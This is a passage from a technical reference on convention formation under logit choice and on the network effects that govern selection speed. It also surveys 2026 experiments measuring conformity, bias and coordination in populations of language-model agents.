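*L*<sub>A</sub>(1 + *m*)/2 − *L*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *m*)/2 = ½(*L*<sub>A</sub> + *L*<sub>B</sub>)(*m* + *h*), where *h* = (*L*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>)/(*L*<sub>A</sub> + *L*<sub>B</sub>).

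Putting this gain into the logit formula gives the chance of choosing A as ½[1 + tanh β(*m* + *h*)], with β = (*L*<sub>A</sub> + *L*<sub>B</sub>)/(4τ). The conformity strength β measures how sharply agents follow the majority, and the bias *h* measures which format they lean toward when the group is evenly split. Noise affects β but not *h*, which depends only on the payoffs. In the formats game the losses are 2 and 3, so β = 1.25/τ and *h* = −0.2. The negative sign means agents lean toward B.

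De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, use the same choice formula for language-model agents but fit β and *h* to the agents' behaviour instead of calculating them from payoffs.

### When both conventions persist

In a large population, the share of agents on A rises if the fraction of revising agents who choose A is larger than that share, and falls if it is smaller. The share stays constant when the two are equal, which requires *m* = tanh β(*m* + *h*).

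The right-hand side is an S-shaped curve in *m* whose slope never exceeds β. If β is 1 or less, the curve meets the line *m* only once, so there is a single balance point. If β is above 1 and the bias is small, it meets the line three times. The two outer points are stable, one with most agents on A and the other with most on B. The middle point is unstable and separates the starting positions that lead to one stable point from those that lead to the other.

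As the bias towards B grows, the middle point and the one near all-A move together until they merge and disappear. At that moment the curve only touches the line, so its slope there is exactly 1. The slope of tanh β(*m* + *h*) is β(1 − tanh² β(*m* + *h*)), which at a balance point equals β(1 − *m*²). Setting this to 1 gives *m* = √(1 − 1/β). Solving the balance equation for *h* gives *h* = (1/β) artanh *m* − *m*, and substituting the value of *m* gives the boundary:

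|*h*| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

When β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than this value, both conventions persist. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same boundary, which physicists call the spinodal line. A modest change in noise moves the formats game across it.

| | τ = 0.625 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity strength β | 2 | 1.25 |
| Largest bias at which both conventions persist | 0.266 | 0.062 |
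| Bias in the formats game | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share on A at the stable balance points | 93.7% and 0.9% | 6.4% |
| Share on A needed at the start to stay mostly on A | More than 71.5% | None is enough |

At τ = 0.625, A's initial share determines which convention the population settles on. Because agents' choices are noisy, that share must be above A's 60% adoption threshold for A to prevail. When 60% of their partners use A, agents are indifferent and choose A only half the time, so its share falls. The boundary between the two regimes is at τ ≈ 0.73.

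Because a convention can last this long, Becker argues that theorists should ask which convention a population reaches first, as well as which one is stochastically stable. In Becker's simulations, populations with concentrated links settled sooner but were less likely to settle on the best convention. Dense networks with evenly spread links did well on both speed and the quality of the convention reached.

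### Why the wait grows with the population

The balance near all-A would last forever only in an infinite population. In a finite one, a large enough random fluctuation eventually carries the share on A below 71.5%. From 93.7%, this takes a net loss of about 22 agents in every 100, even though revisions tend to push the share back up. Each additional agent that must be lost makes the fluctuation less likely by some factor, and the number that must be lost is proportional to the population, so the probability of escape shrinks exponentially with population size.

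The Gibbs formula for logit choice gives the rate. If *x* is the share on A, the logarithm of its long-run probability, per agent and up to a constant, is approximately

(2.5*x*² − 3*x*)/τ − *x* ln *x* − (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*).

The first part comes from the potential, and the rest comes from the number of ways to choose which agents use A. At τ = 0.625, the expression is −0.751 at the balance near all-A and −0.789 at the unstable point. The gap is 0.0389 per agent, so each additional 100 agents multiply the wait by about e<sup>3.89</sup>, or 49.

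The expected wait is about 1,000 revisions per agent with 100 agents, about 47,000 with 200, and more than 10<sup>18</sup> with 1,000. If agents revise once an hour, the waits are about six weeks, about five years, and far longer than the age of the universe. A small trial could therefore switch from A to B within weeks, while a full-sized deployment of identical agents stayed on A permanently. The gap for leaving B is about 0.80 per agent, so B remains the long-run prediction at all three sizes.

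At τ = 1, there is no unstable point to get past. A large population that starts entirely on A loses its A majority after about six revisions per agent, whatever its size.

*Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) proves that this division holds generally for well-mixed logit choice between two actions. Below a critical noise level, the wait grows exponentially with the population, and above it the wait has an upper limit that doesn't depend on population size. The paper expresses noise as the error rate when everyone still uses the old convention. In the formats game, B displaces A quickly if agents in an all-A population err more than about 6% of the time. Above an error rate of about 12%, the risk-dominant convention wins quickly however small its advantage. When the two losses are almost equal, that error rate corresponds to β = 1.

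More noise speeds up selection but makes coordination less complete. At τ = 1, about 6% of agents still use A after the population has settled on B, compared with about 1% at τ = 0.625. An operator could avoid most of this loss of coordination by raising the noise only temporarily. If a large population has settled near all-A at τ = 0.625, about three revisions per agent at τ = 1 bring the share on A below 71.5%, and the population continues to B after the noise returns to τ = 0.625.

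The variation can come from permanent differences in how much agents like each action instead of from errors. Kreindler and Young point out that a large population behaves the same way in either case, provided that these differences follow the appropriate distribution. A mixed population of agents might therefore abandon a metastable convention much sooner than one of near-identical copies.

Limited information can also remove the barrier. Kreindler and Young describe a result by William Sandholm about agents who respond to small random samples. Suppose each agent in the formats game sees two others at random and makes a best response without mistakes. B is the best response if at least one of the two uses it. If a share *y* of a large population uses B, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *y*)², which is larger than *y* while both formats are in use. B therefore grows from any positive share,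 and goes from 1% to half the population in fewer than five revisions per agent. With samples of three, an agent needs to see at least two B users, and B grows only if it starts with more than half the population.

### Fast selection on a ring

A well-mixed population has to switch from A to B as a whole, but on a ring B can take hold in many places independently. Ellison used this to show that if agents make best responses with a small, constant error rate, the wait for B on a ring stays bounded as the population grows.

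Suppose agents in the formats game are on a large ring with two neighbours each, start on A, revise one at a time and err in 1% of revisions. A mistaken B user starts a lasting block if either neighbour revises before it does, which happens two thirds of the time. In the time it takes each agent to revise once, about one agent in 150 starts such a block, and each existing block gains about two members. By a rough calculation, half the ring uses B after about ten revisions per agent, whether it has a thousand members or a million. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% only roughly triples this time, because fewer blocks appear but each grows at the same rate.

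### The shape of the network at low noise

Montanari and Saberi show that the shape of a network affects the speed of selection more than the number of neighbours each agent has. Ellison's comparison of networks in which agents have few neighbours with ones in which everybody meets everybody might suggest instead that having few neighbours makes selection fast.

They assume that agents revise one at a time by logit choice, sum their payoffs over all links, and have a noise level close to zero. They measure the time by which a population that starts in the worst possible state has reached the risk-dominant convention with a probability of about 63%. In terms of the potential used in this reference, this time grows like exp(*D*/τ), where *D* is the largest fall in potential, measured from the starting state, that the population cannot avoid on its way to that convention.

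On a ring of A users, the first agent to use B breaks two A–A links worth 2 each, so the potential falls by 4. The next agent to switch gains 1, as do almost all after it, so *D* is 4 for a ring of any length.

On a square grid where each agent has four neighbours, B cannot spread from any finite group by best response alone, but mistakes can add the B users it needs. The critical group is a two-by-three block of B users plus one more next to a longer side. Creating it lowers the potential by 16. Agents in the other two places along that side then switch to B because they gain by doing so. Starting each later row never takes the potential below that level, so *D* is 16 on any large grid.

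If 100 agents are all linked to each other, 40 must switch before the next one gains by switching, and *D* is 4,020. Dividing each agent's payoffs by its number of partners, 99, reduces *D* to about 41, but *D* still grows with the population.

| Network | *D* in the formats game | Effect of a larger population |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, two neighbours | 4 | None |
| Large square grid, four neighbours | 16 | None |
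| 100 agents, all linked | 4,020 | Grows with the square of the population |
| Random network, same number of neighbours for all (at least three) | Depends on the network | Grows at least in proportion to the population |

Selection time stays bounded as the population grows on a grid, but increases exponentially with population size on a random network where each agent has four neighbours, even though both networks have the same number of links. In a grid, a large block has few links to the outside relative to its size, so its boundary matters less as it grows. In a random network, nearly every group has many links to the outside until it contains a large share of the population, so new members keep facing pressure from neighbours outside it.

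Montanari and Saberi find that *D* stays bounded on every network whose agents can be placed in a space of fixed dimension, with a limited number in any region and links only over short distances. Selection is slow on highly connected networks only if the bias is not too strong. For random networks, their condition is that the size of the bias times the number of neighbours, *k*, is less than *k* − 2. A bias of 0.2 meets this condition whenever agents have at least three neighbours.

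Adding long-distance links to a grid can change the result, depending on how far they reach. If the chance of a link falls slowly enough with distance, the network behaves like a random one and *D* grows in proportion to the population. If it falls faster, B can spread through most of the network, but small, tightly connected regions take longer to switch. *D* then still grows, but perhaps only slightly more slowly than the logarithm of the population.

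These networks are "fast" only in the sense that the wait does not explode with population size. At τ = 0.25, exp(*D*/τ) is about 9 million on the ring and more than 10<sup>27</sup> on the grid. These figures give only the scale of the wait, because the formula leaves out factors that matter less as noise approaches zero. Kreindler and Young also object to the low-noise approach because, at very low noise, even one agent takes extremely long to leave a convention that all its neighbours follow.

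Montanari and Saberi find a similar contrast for other noisy best-response rules, including the one Ellison used, and for agents who all revise at once. For these rules, their proof of slow selection requires a network where small groups have especially many neighbours outside the group.

### Guarantees for any network

At moderate noise, B, the risk-dominant convention, can spread quickly whatever the shape of the network. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, derive a bound on the expected time until half the population has adopted B. They assume logit choice with payoffs averaged over neighbours, so an agent's error rate doesn't depend on how many neighbours it has.

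Suppose every agent has the same number of neighbours and half the agents use B. Then, on average, half of an agent's neighbours use B, wherever the B users are placed. Their placement affects only how unevenly they are spread among neighbourhoods. The proof consists of finding the least favourable spread and checking whether revising agents would still choose B more than half the time.

For the formats game at τ = 1, the worst case has about 41% of agents with only B neighbours and the rest with 15% of their neighbours on B. The first group chooses B 95.3% of the time and the second 22.3%, for a weighted average of 52.3%. Because this is above 50%, Kreindler and Young show that the expected share on B rises from every state in which B is in the minority. The excess over one half, μ, is 0.023. They prove that the expected wait is less than 0.42/μ revisions per agent on regular networks, which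 here is about 18. On any other network without isolated agents, it is less than 1/μ, or about 43, if adoption is measured by weighting each agent by its number of neighbours.

Their general condition uses the payoff gain, the difference between the two losses divided by the smaller one. Selection is fast on every network if the gain is above 83% and agents who see nobody using the new convention adopt it at least 5% of the time. With a gain of at least 150%, the expected wait is under 80 revisions per agent. In their example, a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider weekly and initially choose the best response nine times out of ten, it spreads widely in less than seven months on any network.

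B's gain in the formats game is only 50%, so the 5% guarantee does not apply. By the same calculation, a guarantee for this game requires an error rate of about 7% among agents who see only A users. At τ = 0.625 the error rate is 3.9%, which is too low for a guarantee on all networks, as the well-mixed case confirms.

On some networks, selection is guaranteed to be fast even at lower noise. If one neighbour on the new convention is enough to make it every agent's best response, selection is fast at any fixed positive noise level. In the formats game, one neighbour is enough only if no agent has more than two neighbours. On a ring at τ = 0.625, the bound is 27 revisions per agent for a population of any size. A well-mixed population of a thousand agents with the same payoffs and noise level would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> revisions per agent.

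The bounds describe the worst case, and selection is faster on many networks. They also do not depend closely on the logit formula. Kreindler and Young obtain similar results when agents best respond to payoffs with random variation, such as normally distributed noise. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, by Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, extends this approach to directed networks, where influence can run one way. Such bounds are useful for systems whose links keep changing, because an operator may be able to measure error rates but not the network.

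### Why two distinct options matter

Local networks have a speed advantage because agents must choose between separate conventions. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, instead study agents who can take any position between 0 and 1 and repeatedly move to the average position of their neighbours. In this model, a fully linked population agrees in a time that does not grow with its size, while on a ring the time grows with the square of the number of agents.

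Averaging agents have no barrier to cross, since each can move a little towards its neighbours without risking a complete mismatch. The only delay is the time information takes to travel, and more links shorten it. If agents were choosing a number, such as a default time limit, instead of one of two incompatible formats, linking them all together would speed up agreement. No value would be risk-dominant, and in this model the agents would agree on an average of their starting values, in which agents with more neighbours count for more.

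## How language-model agents respond to what others do

A language-model agent reads a prompt, which may list what other agents have chosen, and generates an answer. Nobody programs a revision rule into the agent, but researchers can measure the rule it follows by varying the information about others in the prompt, recording how often the agent gives each answer, and testing which formula best predicts the answers.

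The evidence below comes from eight studies published between April and September 2026. Most of them tested models smaller or older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and even the newest, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, now have successors.

### Forecasting partners or repeating what paid

An agent can learn from experience in two different ways. In fictitious play, it assumes its partners will keep choosing each action as often as they have so far, and picks the best reply to that forecast. In reinforcement learning, it favours whichever action has earned it the most.

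In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (June 2026) compared the two rules by running 432 simulations of a naming game with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each simulation had 16 agents with three neighbours each. In every round, two linked agents each chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. The prompt listed the agent's last two, five or ten interactions, including its partners' choices.

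Suppose an agent remembers two interactions, and in both it chose M while its partner chose Y. An agent using fictitious play predicts that its partner will choose Y, so it values Y at 100 points and every other letter at −50. An agent using reinforcement learning values M at −50 and each untried letter at 0. It has no reason to prefer Y to the other eight untried letters, because it has never earned anything from any of them.

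Mehdizadeh and Hilbert added logit noise to both rules and fitted the noise level separately for each run. Fictitious play gave a higher probability to the letters agents chose than reinforcement learning did at all three memory lengths, and the difference was largest when agents remembered only two interactions. After the early rounds, the two rules usually ranked the same letters highest, but reinforcement learning still fitted worse because it more often gave a high probability to a letter the agent did not choose.

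Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which picked the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% and 94.2% of cases, respectively. This comparison covers single decisions, not the behavior of whole populations of those models.

With no history to go on, Gemini chose the ten letters about equally often in 2,000 trials, so it didn't start out favoring any of them. But it could still have been copying the most common letter without considering the points. A match earns the same number of points whatever the letter. If a share *b* of an agent's remembered partners chose a letter, that letter is worth 150*b* − 50 points on average, so the best reply is always the letter that partners used most. An agent that ignored the points and copied the most common letter would therefore make the same choices. The agent is also asked which letter is "most likely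 to result in a success", which encourages it to forecast its partner's choice.

On either reading, these agents resemble those in Young's model, who respond to a small sample of recent plays. An agent that remembers two interactions can change its letter after meeting one or two unusual partners, however large the population is. When agents had longer memories, old experience outweighed new, and more populations stayed split between letters.

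### Following a majority when nothing is at stake

In a May 2026 study, De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models without payoffs: Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, a Flash model from the Gemini 2.5 family, and GPT-5 mini (which they call ChatGPT) with its reasoning effort set to the minimum. Each agent saw a shuffled list of the other agents' opinions, under random names, and had to reply with the opinion it supported. It had no memory and did not see its own previous opinion. Most of the 100 pairs of opinions were political, but a few were not, such as cats against dogs.

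For almost all models and pairs, the chance of choosing the first opinion followed the S-shaped curve of logit choice, ½[1 + tanh β(*m* + *h*)], where *m* is now that opinion's lead over the other. The fitted values of *h* give a measured counterpart of the adoption threshold. An agent is equally likely to give either answer when *m* = −*h*, that is, when a share (1 − *h*)/2 of the others hold the first opinion. If the bias *h* towards that opinion is 0.3, for example, the threshold is 35%.

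For each model, every opinion pair is plotted as a point, with β on one axis and the size of the bias on the other. The boundary derived in the previous section separates pairs for which both opinions can persist from pairs for which only the favoured one can. Both opinions can persist for more than 60% of pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with ChatGPT.

De Marzo and colleagues then tested the boundary on whole populations. For each model, they drew 20 pairs at random and ran ten simulations of each, starting with 95% of agents on the opinion that the model disfavours. The curve fitted to single answers mostly predicted the outcome. Populations stayed with the disfavoured opinion when the fitted point lay inside the boundary and returned to the favoured one when it lay outside.

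The outcome depends on both the model and the question. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on the first. When 90% began with the second, almost every run settled on the second. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model always settled on renewable energy, even when the starting split strongly favoured fossil fuels. Llama 3.1 8B always moved towards gender self-identification, whatever the starting split.

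Some features of the fit suggest that larger deployments would depend at least as much on their starting positions. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed level or rose with group size while bias tended to shrink, perhaps because a longer list of opinions has more influence in the prompt. Larger models usually conformed more than smaller ones in the same family, though the difference was large only for Qwen2.5. Most pairs of models were also biased in similar directions across topics, so an operator who mixes models from different developers can't count on their biases cancelling out.

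### Agreement that comes from a shared bias

*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026), from the same month, found that agents were barely influenced by their neighbours. De Nobili placed copies of one model on a square grid, told each agent only whether its four neighbours were in state "yes" or "no", and asked which state it would like to have. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B, all small and openly available.

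De Nobili separated conformity from bias by comparing the answers agents gave when zero to four of their neighbours said "yes". The answers change a lot across these cases if agents influence one another, but barely change if they merely share a preference. Bias outweighed conformity in all three models, and Phi-4-mini barely responded to its neighbours at any setting.

Even Llama, which responded most to its neighbours, was hard to sway. In the notation used for De Marzo's curve, its fitted values at the lowest sampling temperature correspond to a conformity strength of about 1.4 and a bias of about 2. Since *m* cannot fall below −1, a bias above 1 keeps the favoured answer more likely than not, whatever the neighbours choose. With all four neighbours against that answer, Llama would still give it about 94% of the time.

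When language-model agents would all give the same answer whatever the others did, the population quickly becomes nearly unanimous, but it has not adopted a convention. An operator cannot tell this agreement from a convention by counting how many agents agree. The operator has to show the agents a majority that gives a different answer and see whether they change theirs.

De Marzo's agents may have conformed so much more because they saw 49 opinions instead of four. The difference in wording may also have mattered, since asking which state an agent "would like" means asking for its own preference. De Nobili also swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" in half the runs. Groups of Llama and Phi-4-mini agents settled on the same word either way, so they were biased toward the label, not the state it stood for. In preliminary trials, other phrasings dramatically changed the balance between bias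 and conformity.

### When neighbours give reasons

The agents in these experiments saw only what others had chosen. In *Physics of Agents*, a Stanford-led study by El, Paeng and colleagues (August 2026), agents exchanged short messages. The study simulated about 10,000 communities, usually of 32 agents, that discussed either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each agent had its own persona or area of expertise and received messages in two groups, one from friendly connections and one from unfriendly ones. The agents revised their opinions over eight rounds.

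El and colleagues began with a logistic formula much like logit choice. An agent's odds of holding an opinion depended on its own leaning, plus a pull towards each friendly neighbour's view and an equally strong push away from each unfriendly neighbour's view. They scored predictions so that always guessing "no change" earns 50%. For some models the formula did little better than that, scoring 50.6% for Qwen on mathematics.

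The formula failed because the agents did not treat unfriendly neighbours as opponents. Once El and colleagues let friendly and unfriendly links have different strengths, it predicted the next round with a score of 75% to 86%. The fitted pull of a friendly neighbour ranged from 0.99 to 3.03, and that of an unfriendly neighbour from −0.47 to 0.73. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, the unfriendly value was positive, meaning that agents still moved towards the views of neighbours labelled unfriendly, but less strongly than towards those of friendly neighbours.

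The content of the messages seems to matter, as well as the number of neighbours on each side. In all four models, a friendly neighbour pulled an agent towards its answer to the mathematics problem more strongly when that answer was correct. For GPT-4o-mini, the part of the pull specific to friendly links was 2.29 for correct neighbours and 1.98 for incorrect ones. Correct neighbours may give more persuasive arguments, but agents that can partly solve a problem themselves would also move more readily towards the right answer. The fitted formula estimates each agent's own leaning only roughly, so it may attribute some of that effect to neighbours.

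The formula also works for stronger models. In communities of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored about 80% on both kinds of question. When it had to predict all eight rounds from the starting opinions, the score fell to about 70% on political statements and 67% on mathematics. Part of the difficulty is chance, because when El and colleagues repeated each set-up four times with the same personas, links and question, the repeats often ended differently. A fitted rule can therefore estimate well how often a population will reach each outcome but be unable to predict which one it will reach next time.

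### Sampling temperature and the noise level

A language model's sampling temperature controls how randomly it picks each word. If temperature worked like the noise level τ in logit choice, raising it would weaken conformity but leave the bias unchanged.

Experiments do not support treating the two as the same. De Marzo and colleagues measured the response curves of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and found hardly any difference. In De Nobili's lattice, a higher temperature weakened both conformity and the pull of the favoured label, but the rates differed between models. The label's pull had almost vanished in Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 0.3, while Mistral populations remained nearly unanimous even at 3.2.

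De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, studied how agents' responses to one another affect the time to agreement. In their August 2026 experiments, every agent keeps a list of words. A speaker proposes a word from its list, and a language model answers yes or no for the listener. If the answer is yes, both agents discard all their other words; otherwise, the listener adds the word to its list if it isn't already there. In the classic version of the game, the listener accepts exactly the words already on its list.

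Two acceptance rates describe how far a model departs from the classic rule. Let π be the chance that it accepts a word on its list and φ the chance that it accepts a word that is not. De Nobili and colleagues show that when only two words remain in use, the more common word's lead tends to grow if 3π − 2φ is greater than 1. Under the classic rule, π = 1 and φ = 0, so 3π − 2φ equals 3.

| Model | Accepts a listed word, coldest to hottest (π) | Accepts an unlisted word (φ) | Effect of heat on time to agreement |
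|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 100% to 55% | Up to about 50% early in the hottest runs | About four times as long |
| Mistral 7B | About 100% throughout | At most about 15%, and only early on | None |
| Phi-3 14B | About 75% to 30% | Close to zero | Coldest runs slowest with 150 agents |

The temperatures in the table range from 0.05 to 2. At the top of that range, Llama often switches from its own words to unfamiliar ones. Early in the runs at the highest temperatures, 3π − 2φ is below 1, and the population makes little progress until φ declines.

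In Phi-3's lowest-temperature runs with 150 agents, listeners accumulated about 34 words each, and the population failed to agree within 175,000 interactions. In the highest-temperature runs, word lists stayed short and the agents did agree. More randomness therefore sped up agreement in these Phi-3 groups, whereas it slowed agreement in Llama. The Phi-3 effect is less certain, because a fit across groups of 50 to 150 agents suggests that higher temperatures slow agreement slightly, with a large margin of error.

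Phi-3's low acceptance rate may also reflect the question's wording more than the model. The listener is shown its list of words and the question "Do we add w to the list?", with the proposed word in place of w. If the word is already on the list, "no" is a sensible answer, but the simulation counts it as a failure to agree. The prompt also does not mention that "yes" will erase the rest of the list. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that wording can bias the listener, but they did not test alternatives.

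### Stag hunts and partners who may not cooperate

None of these experiments can show whether agents prefer a rewarding convention or a safe one, because the options had either equal payoffs or no payoff. A stag hunt can test this if the more rewarding convention is not also the safer one.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) has the widest coverage, testing 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Two of the games were stag hunts, which Affonso grouped with four others to measure coordination. The models' coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with no systematic difference between developers. This narrow range is evidence that the models are about equally good at coordinating, but it doesn't show which equilibrium each favours, because two agents who both hunt hare have coordinated as successfully as two who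 both hunt stag.

Models differed far more in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting no matter what the other does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Cooperation rates also changed between generations, but in no consistent direction. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

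These games have only one equilibrium when players meet once, but Affonso's players met for several rounds and saw the full history, so their choices show how they respond to a partner. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5% after its partner had defected. For GPT-5 Nano, the figures were 2.1% and 1.0%. An operator who switches models may therefore replace an agent that reciprocates with one that ignores its partner's behaviour.

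Some models also look ahead, which the standard revision rules do not allow for. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds but never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. A myopic agent would have defected from the start. Agents with such foresight might adopt a rewarding convention early to get others to follow. Affonso tested the newest models only against programmed opponents and only once in each condition, so the figures for individual models are rough.

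*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, September 2026) studied stag hunts in groups of up to five agents, all running the same model. The agents chose in turn between stag and hare. Stag gave a payoff of 4 if enough agents chose it and 0 if not, while hare always gave 2. The seven models included GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Llama 3.1 8B. In each corrupted group, the simulation secretly reversed some agents' choices before the others saw them, and it calculated the payoffs from the reversed choices.

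The agents kept choosing stag even under heavy corruption, in which the simulation reversed some of their choices. In groups of five, where success required three agents to choose stag, their original choices would have succeeded in 97% of rounds with one corrupted agent and 78% with four. Actual success fell from 97% to 12%, mostly because of the reversals. Someone who saw only the outcomes would wrongly conclude that nearly all the agents had switched to the safe option.

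To test whether choices followed payoffs, Liu and colleagues used the reports visible at the time to estimate the chance that another agent would choose stag, then calculated whether stag or hare had the higher expected payoff. Uncorrupted agents chose the option with the higher expected payoff in 83% to 85% of 2,852 choices, depending on how the calculation treated earlier rounds. The figure was only about 62% for Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest of the seven models. Agents were also about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the earlier reports they could see were of stag than when none were.

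The result is weaker evidence about equilibrium selection than it first appears, because payoff dominance and the test for risk dominance both favour stag in the five-agent game that Liu and colleagues examine most closely. They describe hare as the risk-dominant choice. But if each of the other four agents is equally likely to choose either action, at least two of them choose stag with probability 11/16, so stag pays 2.75 on average against 2 for hare. By the same calculation, stag is the better choice if each of the others chooses it with a probability of at least 39%.

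If all five had to hunt stag, the threshold would be 84% and the criteria would conflict. The overall match rate pools games where the criteria conflict with games where they agree. Agents also chose stag on most turns when corruption was light, so a rule that always recommended stag would have matched many of their choices too. The prompt also gave them the goal of helping the group reach the "best equilibrium", which is close to specifying which one to select.

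### A game that requires 90% confidence

The game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, published in July 2026, has a much sharper conflict. At a query cost of 0.10, two agents each earn most if both pay for a query, but an agent should query only if it is at least 90% sure that its partner will too. In general, the required probability is 0.70 plus twice the cost, so it reaches 100% at a cost of 0.15. Above that cost, an agent earns more by working locally even if its partner is certain to query. Yet until the cost reaches 0.30, both agents earn more if they both query than if they both work locally.

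With the same payoffs and a query cost of 0.15, GPT-5.6 Sol queried 98.9% of the time and Fable 5 only 5.6%. Even when queries were free and the threshold was 70%, Fable 5 queried only 55.6% of the time.

Sol responded to payoffs, but not in the way best response predicts. It queried 70% of the time at a cost of 0.30 and only 4.4% at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 also queried less as the cost rose, from 100% of the time when queries were free to 45.6% at 0.30 and 13.3% at 0.40. Both models switched away from querying near the cost at which two querying agents stop earning more than two local ones, which is higher than the 0.15 at which querying stops being a best reply.

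An agent would behave this way if it expected its partner to do whatever it did itself. In the formats game, such an agent would compare the payoff of 5 when both use A with the payoff of 3 when both use B, and choose A. Its adoption threshold of 60% would not affect the choice. Agents could therefore reach the payoff-dominant convention without copying high earners or switching in groups, and none of the selection results based on best response would apply to them.

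### Payoffs, wording or habit

Payoffs clearly guide the choices of capable models that know them, but how a prompt presents the decision affects which payoffs guide them. A second experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* shows this for the same models. It fixed the partner's behaviour so that a query always led both to succeed, and varied the agent's share of the joint reward. A query benefited the agent only if its share exceeded 0.35 plus the cost of the query.

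With the partner fixed, Sol followed its own payoff almost exactly. It never queried when querying would lose it 0.05 and always queried when querying would gain it 0.05. The share at which it switched differed from the prediction by 0.013 on average. Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open-weight model, came nearly as close, with an average difference of 0.024.

Fable queried in 97.9% of the decisions in which a query would lower its net payoff. It correctly answered every question about which option had the higher payoff, so it had not misunderstood the payoffs. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. But in the open game, where a query could protect the other agent in the same way, Fable almost never queried when doing so subtracted 0.15 from its payoff. Neither concern for its own payoff nor a constant concern for the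 other agent explains both results.

When the prompt specifies no payoffs, the model's habits have more influence. The bias in De Marzo's curves and the attachment to a word in De Nobili's lattice both come from the model, and majorities overcome the bias much more easily than the attachment. Wording can also affect the outcome. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of their introduction, presenting the others' opinions as, for instance, a survey or a group discussion. The curve stayed S-shaped in every version, but β and *h* changed enough that, for some pairs of opinions, both could persist under one version and only one under another. An operator who wants to know an agent's adoption threshold therefore has to measure it with the prompt the agent will receive.

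## Which convention populations of language-model agents settle on

The naming game shows how a convention forms when the payoffs do not favor any particular word. Researchers most often use a version with language-model agents in which any two agents can meet, unlike the fixed-network version described in the previous section. The payoffs are the same in both versions. Both agents gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they differ. Agents usually remember five interactions, including their partners' words, and the prompt does not mention a wider population.

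With two words, an agent that abandons either convention on its own loses 150 points, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance selects one, just as neither selects which side of the road to drive on. Both conventions take the same number of mistakes to leave, and they have the same potential because every matching link adds 150 whichever word it uses. Under any revision rule that treats the words alike, each should win half of all runs, or a tenth if there are ten words. If one word wins more often, its advantage must come from the agents' first choices or from how they respond to one another.

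### A lean that only a history reveals

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents and a pool of ten letters. They tested three generations of Llama, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, agents in a group came to agree on one letter. Groups of all but the oldest Llama model did so within 15 rounds, where a round has as many interactions as there are agents. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing among all 26 letters.

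Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, partly because of agents' first choices. When the pool included A, groups always settled on it, because agents with no history overwhelmingly picked it. But groups of Claude or Llama 2 agents also favoured some letters in a set of ten others, even though the agents showed no significant preference among them at first.

To find the source, Ashery and colleagues reduced the pool to two letters, Q and M. Agents of all four models chose each letter about equally often when they had no history, yet groups of these agents favoured one letter. In Llama 3.1, the difference appeared by an agent's third choice. If both earlier partners had used the same letter, the agent followed them at least about 99% of the time. The table shows what the agent did when one partner had used Q and the other M.

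| First interaction | Second interaction | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 54.9% |
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 84.8% |
| Played Q, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 93.6% |
| Played M, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 15.9% |

The first two histories are the same except that Q and M are swapped, and so are the last two. If the agent treated the letters alike, the percentages in each pair would add up to 100. They add up to about 140 and 110, so the agent leans towards M in both pairs. An agent that only counted its partners' letters would be indifferent in all four rows, which is when a slight lean can most affect the choice.

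Ashery and colleagues describe the result as a collective bias that can emerge without individual bias, which is true only if individual bias means a preference in an agent's first choice. A single agent already leans towards M, but researchers have to give it a history to detect this.

### The data-leakage objection

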